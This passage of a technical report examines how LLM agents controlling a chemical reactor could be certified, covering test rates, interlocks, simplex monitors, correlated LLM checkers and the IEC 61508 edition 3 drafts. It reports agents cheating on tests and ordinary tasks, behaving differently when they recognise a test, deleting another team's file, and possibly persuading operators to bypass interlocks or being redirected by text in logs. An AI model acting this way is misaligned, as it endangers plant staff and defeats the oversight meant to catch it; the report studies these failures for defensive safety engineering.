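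Telling the agent not to cheat helps only partly. Kouremetis found that his strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although cheating increased in four of the 22 models.

None of this measures how often agents act more safely because they recognise a test, which is the worse problem for a safety claim. Engineers can reduce this problem by feeding the agent live plant data while sending its commands only to a log. Within a single decision, the agent then has little evidence that its commands aren't carried out, though over several steps it might notice that the valve never moves. This method also captures real emergencies only as often as the plant has them, about once a year.

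### Parallel copies, simulation and rare-event sampling

A company could run a thousand copies of an agent at once and accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 in 300 hours, or less than two weeks. Daniels and Tudor object that a million copies running for an hour each give no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. This objection is strong for an agent that runs continuously and keeps notes, because no copy in the test would have run for more than two weeks. It is much weaker for an agent that starts afresh for each emergency.

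Simulation can test an agent in emergencies that would be unsafe to stage in the plant, sometimes faster than real time. But the simulated plant may not behave like the real one. A simulator includes only the faults its developers programmed, so an agent could pass every run and still fail when deposits block a pressure sensor in a way nobody had modelled.

With rare-event sampling, engineers deliberately test dangerous inputs more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If P(x) is how often input x occurs in service and G(x) is how often the engineers test it, each failure counts with weight P(x)/G(x). Suppose one order in 1,000 says "hold the feed" and the agent always misreads it. With ordinary sampling, engineers need about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. If half of the test orders use the phrase, they see it almost at once. In 100 tests they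 would count about 50 failures, each with weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001,

which is correct. The method depends on knowing that the phrase is risky and how common it is. A dangerous phrase that nobody thought of gets fewer tests than before, because half of them now go to this one.

Another form of rare-event sampling saves the simulation whenever the pressure gets closer to the limit and starts many new runs from that point. This works well when accidents build up through measurable near misses, as a runaway reaction does. But Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than because some identifiable stress gets too high, so an LLM agent may misread a word without any near miss first.

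### Why a benchmark rate is not a PFD

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The table compares some of the results, including several from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), with the 0.2% of demands that the reactor's trip may miss.

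| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Multiple of the trip's limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | about 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | about 255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 314 |

A PFD is the share of demands on one safety function in which that function fails. This test measures neither those failures nor those demands, so its 0.8% should not be read as SIL 2, even though the number falls in that range. The test counts only cheating, so it would miss an agent that honestly misreads "hold the feed". It would also count a deleted file, even though the deletion would not cause a vessel to burst.

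The rate also depends on which scenarios the company wrote, and the average weights all 25 equally. An average of 0.8% could mean that the model cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the others. A plant's own rate would then depend on how often it met that scenario, and could be zero or far above 0.8%. Scenarios from other sources can give a very different impression. Bensalem and colleagues cite an older benchmark on which none of 16 agents had a safety score above 60%.

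A model that never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios would only have been shown to cheat in fewer than about 12% of new ones, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. The plant's agent would also have its own prompt, tools and memory, which the benchmark did not test. The owner could reasonably use the table to avoid the models at the bottom, but would still need to test the agent in 1,500 emergencies.

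## Putting a separate safety system around the agent

The design most likely to be certified leaves protection to a simple conventional system. Because that system shuts the valve, nobody has to prove that the agent misses fewer than one emergency in 500. The assessor examines the conventional system against the full standard and treats the agent as a source of demands on it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that machine-learning components are hard to assure, so engineers limit the parts of a system that people have to trust highly.

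### Trips, interlocks and action validators

A trip responds to the state of the plant, in this case the pressure, regardless of what made it rise. An interlock acts earlier, on the command. It might block a command to open the feed valve unless cooling water is flowing, the stirrer is turning, the vessel is warm enough for the reaction and the batch has not yet had its full charge. Both devices read their own sensors and run a few lines of logic in a safety controller. Neither uses the agent's text as input, so how the agent arrived at the command does not affect them.

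An action validator does a similar job in software, checking each tool call against rules before the call runs. Bensalem and colleagues cite two examples. AgentSpec, a small language for writing such rules, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents, found 90.1% of the rules it should have applied.

Some validators predict the consequences of a command. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model sets purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A rule-based gate runs a copy of the simulated column 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets. If the copy breaks any of nine limits, the gate blocks the proposal and the column keeps the last accepted targets. An engineer can replay every decision. But the gate and the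 column used the same simulation, so the gate's predictions were more accurate than they would be in a real plant. An assessor would have to examine the process model as well as the nine limits.

### The simplex architecture

Shutting a valve is a crude response, and some equipment needs continued control to stay safe. The simplex architecture switches to another controller instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Researchers originally proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and upgrading controllers during operation, so it suits a language model that its supplier replaces every few months.

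*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller does not have to do the agent's job. On the reactor, it could stop the feed, turn the cooling to full and keep stirring until the reaction has finished, even though it would never make a good batch this way. Engineers also do not need access to the agent's internals. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating industrial advice from language models, cites a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers that nobody can inspect.

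Deciding when to switch is the hard part, because the safe controller must still be able to recover. In an invented example, the vessel is at 90 °C, it is safe up to 120 °C, and each kilogram of unreacted feed can heat it by one degree. The vessel can then safely hold 30 kg of unreacted feed. If the valve takes ten seconds to close and the feed runs at 0.2 kg a second, another 2 kg will enter after the switch, so the monitor must switch at 28 kg. This limit is cautious because the calculation ignores cooling.

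A safe controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it provably recovers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that a simplex system can give the main controller only as much freedom as this region allows. They enlarge the region by giving the monitor several safe controllers to choose from. In their tests, the system kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults, although the robot's main controller had learned by imitation and had no certificate. The main alternative, a safety filter, adjusts each command by solving an optimisation problem during operation. Jäger and colleagues warn that it can make commands chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

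### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that were not developed to aerospace standards. It addresses how to set safe boundaries and how much the protection must cover. According to ASTM, the protective components must still meet design assurance requirements. The developer therefore does the usual assurance work on the monitor and the backup, and omits it only for the complex function.

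The practice's 2021 title covers aircraft systems in general, but the title of an earlier revision covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the American aviation regulator, discuss that earlier revision.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a paper on monitors for language models, argues that certification frameworks must change to accept evidence gathered during operation. That is true of standards that judge a component only by its development. The problem is smaller under IEC 61508, which already lets an owner pair an uncertified control system with a certified protection system.

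### Independence and freedom from interference

ISO 26262 distinguishes two properties that the surrounding system needs. Freedom from interference means that a failure of one element cannot spread to another and make it unsafe. Independence also requires that no single cause can make both fail. An interlock running on its own processor could be free from interference by the agent and still fail along with it if both relied on the same faulty flow meter.

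The standard uses independence in a procedure called decomposition, which lets engineers split a safety requirement between two redundant elements and develop one or both to a lower grade than the original. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at ordinary quality management. Only the last split is realistic for a language model, because even ASIL A requires software methods that a model cannot satisfy. The monitor must then meet the full ASIL D, and the model does not count toward meeting the requirement.

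On the reactor, the owner would have to check at least the following connections.

| Shared item | How one fault could defeat both | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Trip settings | The agent raises the pressure limit | The agent can read the settings but has no means of writing them |
| Feed valve | The agent's "open" overrides the interlock's "shut" | The interlock cuts the valve's power, and a spring closes it |
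| Network or processor | The agent's traffic delays the interlock | Separate controller with its own wiring |
| Sensors | A blocked pressure line misleads both | Separate sensors and tapping points |
| Operators | The agent persuades someone to bypass the interlock | A key-operated bypass, with approval from a second person |

The last row is the hardest to satisfy because, even if wiring stops the agent from changing a setting, the agent can still give an operator a convincing reason to change it.

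### Fifty dangerous commands a year

The earlier calculation had an agent that caused a dangerous overfeed once every two years. Consider a worse one, or one with more freedom, that sends 50 commands a year that would each cause a dangerous overfeed if the valve obeyed. An interlock checks every command. The owner still tolerates a burst vessel 0.00001 times a year, and the relief valve still fails one time in a hundred, so dangerous overfeeds may get past the interlock

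0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.001 times a year,

or once in 1,000 years.

The interlock's hardware can break, for example if the contacts of its output relay weld together. From then on it blocks nothing, and the next dangerous command arrives about a week later. Each such failure therefore leads to about one overfeed, assuming that the operators then notice and make the repair. The hardware may fail dangerously at most 0.001 times a year, which is

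0.001 / 8,760 ≈ 0.0000001 times an hour.

The interlock's logic can also have a gap. Perhaps it checks the feed valve but not the temperature setpoint, which the agent can lower so that unreacted feed builds up. Nothing has broken, and the interlock misses every command of that kind. If m is the share of dangerous commands it misses, then 50m get through each year, so

m ≤ 0.001 / 50 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000.

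| Dangerous commands a year | Allowed hardware failures per hour | Allowed share of commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.0000001 | 0.00002 |
| 500 | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |

A more error-prone agent sends more commands through the gap in the logic, so the gap has to be smaller. It does not weld more relays. It only shortens the wait between the relay's failure and the overfeed. (If dangerous commands were very rare, staff would often find the broken relay in a routine test before it mattered, and the low demand formula would apply again.)

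Both kinds of failure count toward the same allowance of 0.001 a year. If the owner splits it equally between them, the hardware limit falls to about 0.00000006 an hour, which moves it from the strict end of SIL 2 into SIL 3. The limit on missed commands falls to one in 100,000.

The share m also depends on which commands the agent sends. A new model could send half as many dangerous commands but more of the kind that the interlock misses. Testing is a poor way to establish such a small share, because the rule of three requires 150,000 dangerous commands without a miss. Engineers can do better by keeping the logic simple enough to check every combination of conditions. An interlock with four yes-or-no conditions has only 16. Even then, the four conditions may not cover every way to overfeed the vessel, and the sensors may be wrong.

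A validator that caught 90% of the dangerous commands would let five through each year. With the relief valve as a backup, the vessel would burst about once in 20 years.

### What "100% recall" covers

*Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) tested rule-based checks on a language model's proposals. The design has four layers, and the language model works only in the Monitor layer, which can observe the plant but not act on it. Deterministic Verification and Execution agents make the safety-critical decisions. The checks use the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows how its equipment connects, to determine whether the named device exists and can be operated, whether the proposal agrees with the position the device takes when it fails, and what the action would affect downstream. Each scenario also has a list of forbidden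 actions.

Schall tested the checks in five synthetic scenarios. Three came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used benchmark based on a chemical plant, and the other two were called PolyReactor and Dryer. Schall reports that the checks caught every error in 43 specially written proposals (100% recall). In 50 runs with a language model, the model proposed unsafe actions in 10 to 70% of runs, and the checks again caught every invalid proposal in the categories they covered.

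Because of that last condition, the 100% applies only to errors that the diagram checks and the forbidden lists are designed to catch. A proposal to lower the reactor's temperature setpoint involves a real device and an action it can perform, so it would probably pass unless an engineer had thought to forbid it. Even if the 43 proposals were a random sample of dangerous commands, the result would only support a claim that the system misses no more than about 7% of such commands, which is 3,500 times the reactor's allowance.

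The range of 10 to 70% also affects the calculation. An agent that made 1,000 proposals a year, 10% of them dangerous, would send the interlock 100 dangerous commands, which would halve the share the interlock may miss. The owner therefore still has a reason to choose a good model, even though a good checker makes a poor one less dangerous.

### A robot that stops for people

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built a prototype that stops a robot when a person comes too close. A language model helps engineers turn the text of ISO 13849, the machinery standard, into a rule, and has no part in the robot's operation. The rule is

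distance ≥ maximum speed × response time + braking margin.

At run time, a small neural network finds people in the camera image, and ordinary code applies the rule. Two identical computers do this in parallel and check each other for faults. In a test of 10,000 cycles across three scenes, the average response time was 35 to 40 milliseconds, depending on the scene. The longest was 57.66 milliseconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about 9 centimetres. This measured maximum is not a proven limit, because a later cycle could take longer.

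The team also injected faults. The system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 milliseconds but took 2.0 seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the designers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. The same person could walk more than three metres in that time. The second computer is supposed to maintain protection meanwhile, which works for a single fault but not for a problem that affects both cameras.

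Huang and colleagues present this as a path towards performance level d, ISO 13849's approximate equivalent of SIL 2, and do not claim full certification. The language model is a minor obstacle because engineers can review the rule it helped write. The neural network is a larger obstacle because, if it fails to detect a person in unusual clothing, both computers will probably miss that person. Huang and colleagues report response times for this task, but not rates of missed people.

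### Are three layers necessary?

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer of protection is enough for an LLM agent, because the information needed to judge an action becomes available at different times. They propose three layers. The user layer checks the plan against the user's intentions, permissions and policies before the agent acts. The operational layer uses sensor data to check that the agent is within its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to operate in. The functional layer monitors the motion or process and corrects or stops it.

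Their example is a care robot told to visit three residents. The user layer rejects a plan that ignores rest hours. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, which no one could have known from the instruction. The functional layer stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor. If the first two layers were merged, the robot would have to judge the rooms before seeing them or start acting before checking permission. Merging the last two would leave it without a settled decision about whether it may operate. They say a single component that did all three checks in sequence would still be a three-layer design, with its boundaries hidden.

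They then calculate the probability that all three layers do their job. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities for the separate layers. Without assuming independence,

P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

because the failure probabilities can at worst add up. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the bound is 0.77. If engineers also know how well each layer performs on plans that passed the earlier ones, they can multiply and get an exact result. With 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers, it is

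0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857.

The first bound is sound, but other parts of the calculation are not. A tighter "lower bound", which adds the probabilities that two layers fail together, gives 0.830. The exact formula gives 0.826 for the same inputs, so 0.830 is an upper bound. The two exact results, 0.826 and 0.857, also differ, so the illustrative inputs cannot all be true.

These layers also differ from the reactor's layers of protection. The interlock and the relief valve guard against the same burst, so the vessel is safe if either works, and shared failures raise the risk. In the three-layer design, each layer guards against something different, so all three must work. For given p₁, p₂ and p₃, shared failures then raise the probability that all three work, because the failures overlap. An assessor who confused the two arrangements would get the effect of a shared language model backwards.

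Whether three layers are necessary depends on what "safe" includes. If it means that the vessel does not burst, a pressure trip can be enough, because it works whether or not anyone authorised the batch. Functional safety has relied on fixed worst-case limits for decades, even though they reduce production and Bensalem and colleagues dismiss them as too conservative for practical use. If "safe" also means following the user's intentions and the site's policies, a pressure trip cannot ensure that. The argument for three layers is useful as a list of what an interlock leaves unprotected. The user layer is the hardest to certify by conventional methods because it has to interpret language.

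### Where the design fails

A separate safety system needs a safe state to put the equipment into. Shutting the feed valve is safe only if the cooling can handle what is already in the vessel, and an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Rosenthal's gate normally falls back on the last accepted targets, but at the start of a run there are none. At one operating point it blocked the first proposal in all 50 runs, and each run ended there.

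Some hazards have no good sensor. Few plants measure unreacted feed directly, so engineers infer it from flow and temperature, and the inference can be wrong. Monitors that check camera images can also be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) combined several monitors for a vision system that helps aircraft land. Together they correctly rejected only about half of the sources of error and reduced availability by about 0.3. Huang and colleagues also tried recognising suspicious objects and behaviour. Their average scores were 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, with a score of 0.45 on one dataset.

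A series of individually acceptable steps can also lead to a dangerous state. At one operating point, Rosenthal's language model abandoned the specified target in six of ten runs without the gate and followed the column's drift. The gate passed each early proposal because it looked safe for the next 30 minutes. It later limited the damage, cutting the worst tracking error by 93%, but by then the last accepted target had also drifted. In one case, the gate blocked the model's attempt to return to the specification. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in all ten runs. Rosenthal acknowledges defining unsafe proposals by the same prediction the gate uses, so the gate's 100% detection rate does not reveal this problem.

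An agent can also cause harm through the people it advises. If it wrongly reports a pressure sensor as faulty, it sends no command to the valve, so the interlock has nothing to block. The trip will still act if the pressure rises, unless an operator has bypassed it on the agent's advice. ADMITBench has an independent evaluator check such advice against a series of rules, but the paper describes it as an evaluation tool, not a certified layer of plant protection.

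Frequent intervention also has drawbacks. In Rosenthal's main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, nearly a third. Of these, 534 were blocked because the purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so tiny overshoots by the ordinary controller counted as violations. In 221 cases the gate blocked the specified target and then substituted the same target. Fraunhofer IKS found a milder version of the problem in 10,000 simulated runs of the robot arm it studied for Hitachi. Every protective measure made the arm safer, and combining them made it safer still, but they sometimes intervened when the AI would have finished safely alone. The institute judged the lost productivity acceptable. In a plant, operators who see many needless stops may start to bypass the interlock, so the owner should set targets and limits together and leave a margin between them.

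Finally, a single cause may make both the agent and its protection fail. Traditional monitors often rely on the perception system's estimate of the situation without checking it, according to *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024). If a false temperature reading leads the agent to keep feeding, an interlock that uses the same reading won't stop it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, because identical computers share design faults. Even then, one engineer's mistaken belief about the chemistry could end up in both the agent's prompt and the interlock's specification.

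### Can one language model check another?

A second language model could judge the advice and intentions that an interlock cannot. Its value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, more strongly when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capability rises.

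Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time. They made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, with an average correlation of 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, the study divides the number of judges n by a factor that grows with the correlation ρ:

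effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and ten smaller open-weight judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5.

The effect on a checker is severe. If the agent and its checker each have an error rate of p, the checker repeats a share p + ρ(1 − p) of the agent's errors. At p = 8% and ρ = 0.56 that is 60%, where independence would give 8%. Making both models more accurate would bring the share down only to 56% if the correlation stayed the same. Of the agent's 50 dangerous commands a year, about 30 would still reach the interlock, and the share that the interlock may miss would rise only from 0.00002 to 0.00003. (Judging written answers is not the same as judging valve commands, so the true figure could be better or worse.)

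Choosing a very different model helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with smaller open-weight ones, though on one dataset the three leading models alone gave a more accurate majority verdict. A different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models shared errors too.

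Checking can also fail because each model relies on the others for safety. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programming agents built a program to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The task was designed so that catching nearly every case conflicted with keeping costs low. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. The same model's gap was only 3 points on a news recommender, so the gap on one task is a poor predictor of the gap on another.

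Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems across the whole system. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for safety and authorised to change any part of the program. The study used only Claude models, and its target was a single agent's behaviour, which is far below what the reactor needs.

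An owner who uses a checking model should therefore give it sole responsibility for a stated hazard and the power to stop the action, and should test it on errors the agent has made. It is best used to check messages to operators, where no conventional interlock can help. For the feed valve, the safety calculation should not include any risk reduction from the checking model.

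## AI inside the safety function under IEC 61508 edition 3 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The agent can run the batch without a certificate if it has a conventional trip around it. An owner who wants AI inside the trip needs a way to assess the AI itself, and the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers almost none. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI into classes by how well existing methods can assure it. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in preparation, will add requirements. The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the classes from TR 5469 and relies on TS 22440 for the details.

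### Technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition of TR 5469. It defines three classes of AI technology, which IEC 61508 calls software technology classes:

- Class I is technology that companies can develop and review "using existing functional safety International Standards".
- Class II is technology that they cannot fully develop and review in that way, although they can still identify "additional complementary requirements, methods and techniques" that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
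- Class III is technology that existing standards cannot handle and for which no known methods would satisfy the chosen properties either.

The "properties" are qualities the safety function depends on, such as robustness, and developers choose them for each application. The same network could therefore be class II in one application and class III in another. The class can also depend on the SIL, because methods that reduce risk enough for SIL 1 may not do so for SIL 3. TR 5469 doesn't state this explicitly, but it follows from the definition of class II.

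One component can contain parts of different classes. The C++ libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be class II or III. In the reactor agent, the loop, the tool interface and the program that multiplies the weights could all be class I, so the dispute is about how to classify the weights and the prompt.

Class III covers components that nobody knew how to assure in January 2024, so a new verification method could move a component into class II without any change to it.

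### Usage levels

TR 5469 also grades AI by its connection to the safety function.

| Level | Position of the AI | Example on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to decide automatically | The agent detects high pressure and shuts the valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to decide automatically | A model reports that one of the trip's sensors is drifting |
| B1 | Used only in development, automated decisions possible | An agent writes and releases the trip's code |
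| B2 | Used only in development, no automated decisions | An agent drafts the code and engineers review it |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The agent runs the batch and causes demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The agent summarises old batches from a copy of the logs |

The two examples for level B depend on a generous reading of the official wording, under which B1 applies when automated decision-making "of the function developed using AI technology is possible". Read literally, this would put any AI that helped to write a pressure trip in B1, because a pressure trip always acts automatically. Slides from the IET, a British engineering institution, shorten the two levels to use in development with and without decision making, which suggests that the wording refers to decisions made by the AI.

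The recommended treatment depends on both class and level. Existing safety concepts are enough for class I at any level, and for any class at level D. Class II at levels A1 to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers assemble from the later chapters. No adequate set was known for class III at those levels. At every level except D, the AI must finish learning before it goes into operation.

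Read literally, this entry treats a class III agent guarded by a trip no better than one that replaces the trip. The committee can hardly have intended that. Elsewhere, TR 5469 suggests redesigning a system to reach level C when developers cannot build reliable tests for the AI, and the IET slides' answer for class III is to assure safety outside the AI. The entry is still a useful warning, because an agent at level C affects how often the trip has to act, and no recognised method proves an upper limit on that rate.

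### From properties to acceptance criteria

For class II, TR 5469 describes a procedure based on the "three-stage realization principle". The stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (including training) from data and human knowledge, and the processing and generation of outputs. They are mainly meant to make developers examine the data as well as the software, and they are not a lifecycle.

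Developers choose desirable properties for each stage and break them down into narrower topics. They then find methods for each topic and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. Egawa and Mariani (2022) gave an example from image recognition in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, while TR 5469 was still a draft. The property is verifiability, and one topic is how to tell when verification is complete. The methods include defining a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, and the criteria are performance scores for pixels, images, sequences and datasets.

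There is no fixed list of properties. Egawa and Mariani name specifiability, domain shift, verifiability, robustness, interpretability and explainability. The published text discusses the following properties and risk factors, each of which raises a question about the reactor.

| Property or risk factor | Question for the reactor agent |
|---|---|
| Automation and control | Can an operator notice a bad decision and overrule it in time? |
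| Transparency and explainability | Can engineers find out why the agent left the valve open? |
| Complex environment, vague specification | Does anyone have a complete list of what "stop" can sound like? |
| Data drift and concept drift | Does a new sensor, or a new recipe with different limits, make old behaviour wrong? |
| Learning from the environment | Could the agent earn a good score without making the batch safer? |
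| Malicious input | Could text in a log entry change a valve command? |
| Hardware | Could a memory fault corrupt a weight? |
| Maturity | Does anyone have long experience with this technology in this job? |

Human supervision is not a fully reliable remedy, because people may intervene without understanding why the system is acting as it is. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't know that the road is icy, cannot see why the automated car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

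For the reactor, a developer might start with robustness. The topic could be whether rewording an order changes the agent's action, and the method could be to test reworded orders drawn from the plant's logs. By the rule of three, the criterion would again be 1,500 trials without a wrong valve command, where each trial is an independent order. This number comes from the hazard analysis, not from how accurate good models usually are. TR 5469 warns that better accuracy is not generally enough. The criterion must also agree with the owner's general rule for tolerable risk, such as ALARP, under which the owner reduces risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces.

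The developer sets the thresholds, and no table links them to SILs. Two competent teams could follow every step of the procedure and set thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and an assessor would have no rule for choosing between them.

### What edition 3 covers

The 2025 draft of Part 1 covers class I software, and class II software "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". The clause leaves out class III. This doesn't ban class III software, but its developer cannot claim to conform to a standard that doesn't cover it.

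A note to the same clause allows the SIL concept to be applied to hardware that runs any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore sell a processor suitable for SIL 3 functions and advertise it for language models. A buyer could easily miss that the grade would cover faults in the chip, such as a memory error that corrupts a weight, but not an agent that misreads "hold the feed" on working hardware.

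The draft of Part 3 is worded differently. IEC states that the document applies to class I, then names classes II and III after a semicolon, with no verb. IEC may have meant Part 3 to cover all three classes, or an editor may have dropped the words "does not apply to". The clause also omits the condition about TS 22440, which is referenced only in a note.

The two parts also cite different definitions in Part 4. Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, and Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. Part 3 probably has the right numbers, because 3.2.17 in IEC's draft of Part 4 defines "direct verification", a way of checking a software tool's output. The numbering error is harmless, but the verb missing from Part 3 matters because the developer of a class III model could cite Part 3 as covering it. Part 1 is the better guide to what the committee meant, since its sentence is complete and fits the finding in TR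 5469 that no adequate methods exist for class III.

The final draft adds few requirements of its own for AI. IEC lists definitions of the three classes among the changes to Part 4. It describes the AI change to Part 1 as a clarification of scope, grouped with human factors and security. The specific requirements it mentions there concern human factors and security, and the rest is references to external guidance. IEC's list for Part 3 omits the classes but includes an annex on "data driven systems". In the 2025 draft, the corresponding annex covered systems configured by application data, such as a table of alarm limits, rather than machine learning. Developers of class II software will therefore have to get the details they need from TS 22440.

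### The vote and what remains unknown

IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 for approval on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1, 3 and 4 closed on 13 November. The project listings do not give the result, and no firm publication date is public. The three parts missed a forecast publication date of September 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date.

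The final wording of the two scope clauses is also unknown. IEC may have corrected the sentence in Part 3 or changed the condition on class II in Part 1. National committees vote on a finished text at this stage, so substantial changes before publication are unlikely if they have approved it.

### TS 22440 and what a technical specification can require

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, has the same title as TR 5469 and will have three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body. Developers must use Part 1 together with a functional safety standard, so it cannot replace IEC 61508. Part 2 gives guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a British notice from BSI, and Part 3 gives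 examples of application.

All three parts of ISO/IEC TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. These are the three roles a language model could have at the plant. According to BSI's notice, Part 3 will give specific details on machine learning, but the notice does not mention language models.

Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 matters most because it will contain the requirements. ISO/IEC registered it as a project in May 2024, but its current stage is unclear from public records. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. If edition 3 of IEC 61508 comes out before Part 1, developers of class II software will have to meet requirements that ISO/IEC hasn't published yet. Until it does, certification bodies might disagree about whether to accept a draft.

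A technical report such as TR 5469 contains only guidance. A technical specification can contain "normative" clauses, which anybody claiming to follow the document must fulfil (Ladkin 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). If the final text of edition 3 keeps the draft's condition, those clauses will also bind anyone who claims that class II software conforms to IEC 61508.

According to Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) in *AI and Functional safety*, following a technical specification creates a legal presumption of compliance in Europe only after the specification becomes a European standard, gains an annex that links it to legislation, and appears in the EU's Official Journal. The lack of this legal status may matter less in practice. Myklebust and colleagues expect certification bodies to "require" technical reports and specifications anyway, and Ladkin notes that courts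 treat even purely informative documents as guidance on good practice.

A change of status does not make a document more precise either. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (Ladkin, 2022), by the chair of the German committee that shadows this work, describes a proposal to turn a technical report on cybersecurity into a specification with little change to the text. If TS 22440 only restated TR 5469 with "shall" in each sentence, developers would have to set acceptance criteria but would still have no thresholds. And if nobody knows how to show that a language model is robust, requiring evidence of robustness will keep such models out of safety functions without making any of them safer.

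### The committee's reasons and the objections

TR 5469 argues that measures against systematic faults in hand-written code do not carry over directly to trained models, because a trained model is shaped more by data than by a specification. It also argues that AI might reduce risk in new ways, which a general ban would rule out. BSI's notices add that AI decisions are hard to validate and that AI can behave unpredictably in complex situations. For these reasons, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is writing TS 22440.

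Myklebust and colleagues note that existing safety lifecycles lack steps such as preparing data, training, monitoring for drift and deciding when to retrain. They expect AI inside a process plant's safety functions only in rare cases. They also report that Siemens and NVIDIA led the IEC 61508 work and that NVIDIA led the work on TR 5469. Both companies have relevant expertise, but NVIDIA sells the hardware that runs AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the standards treat AI.

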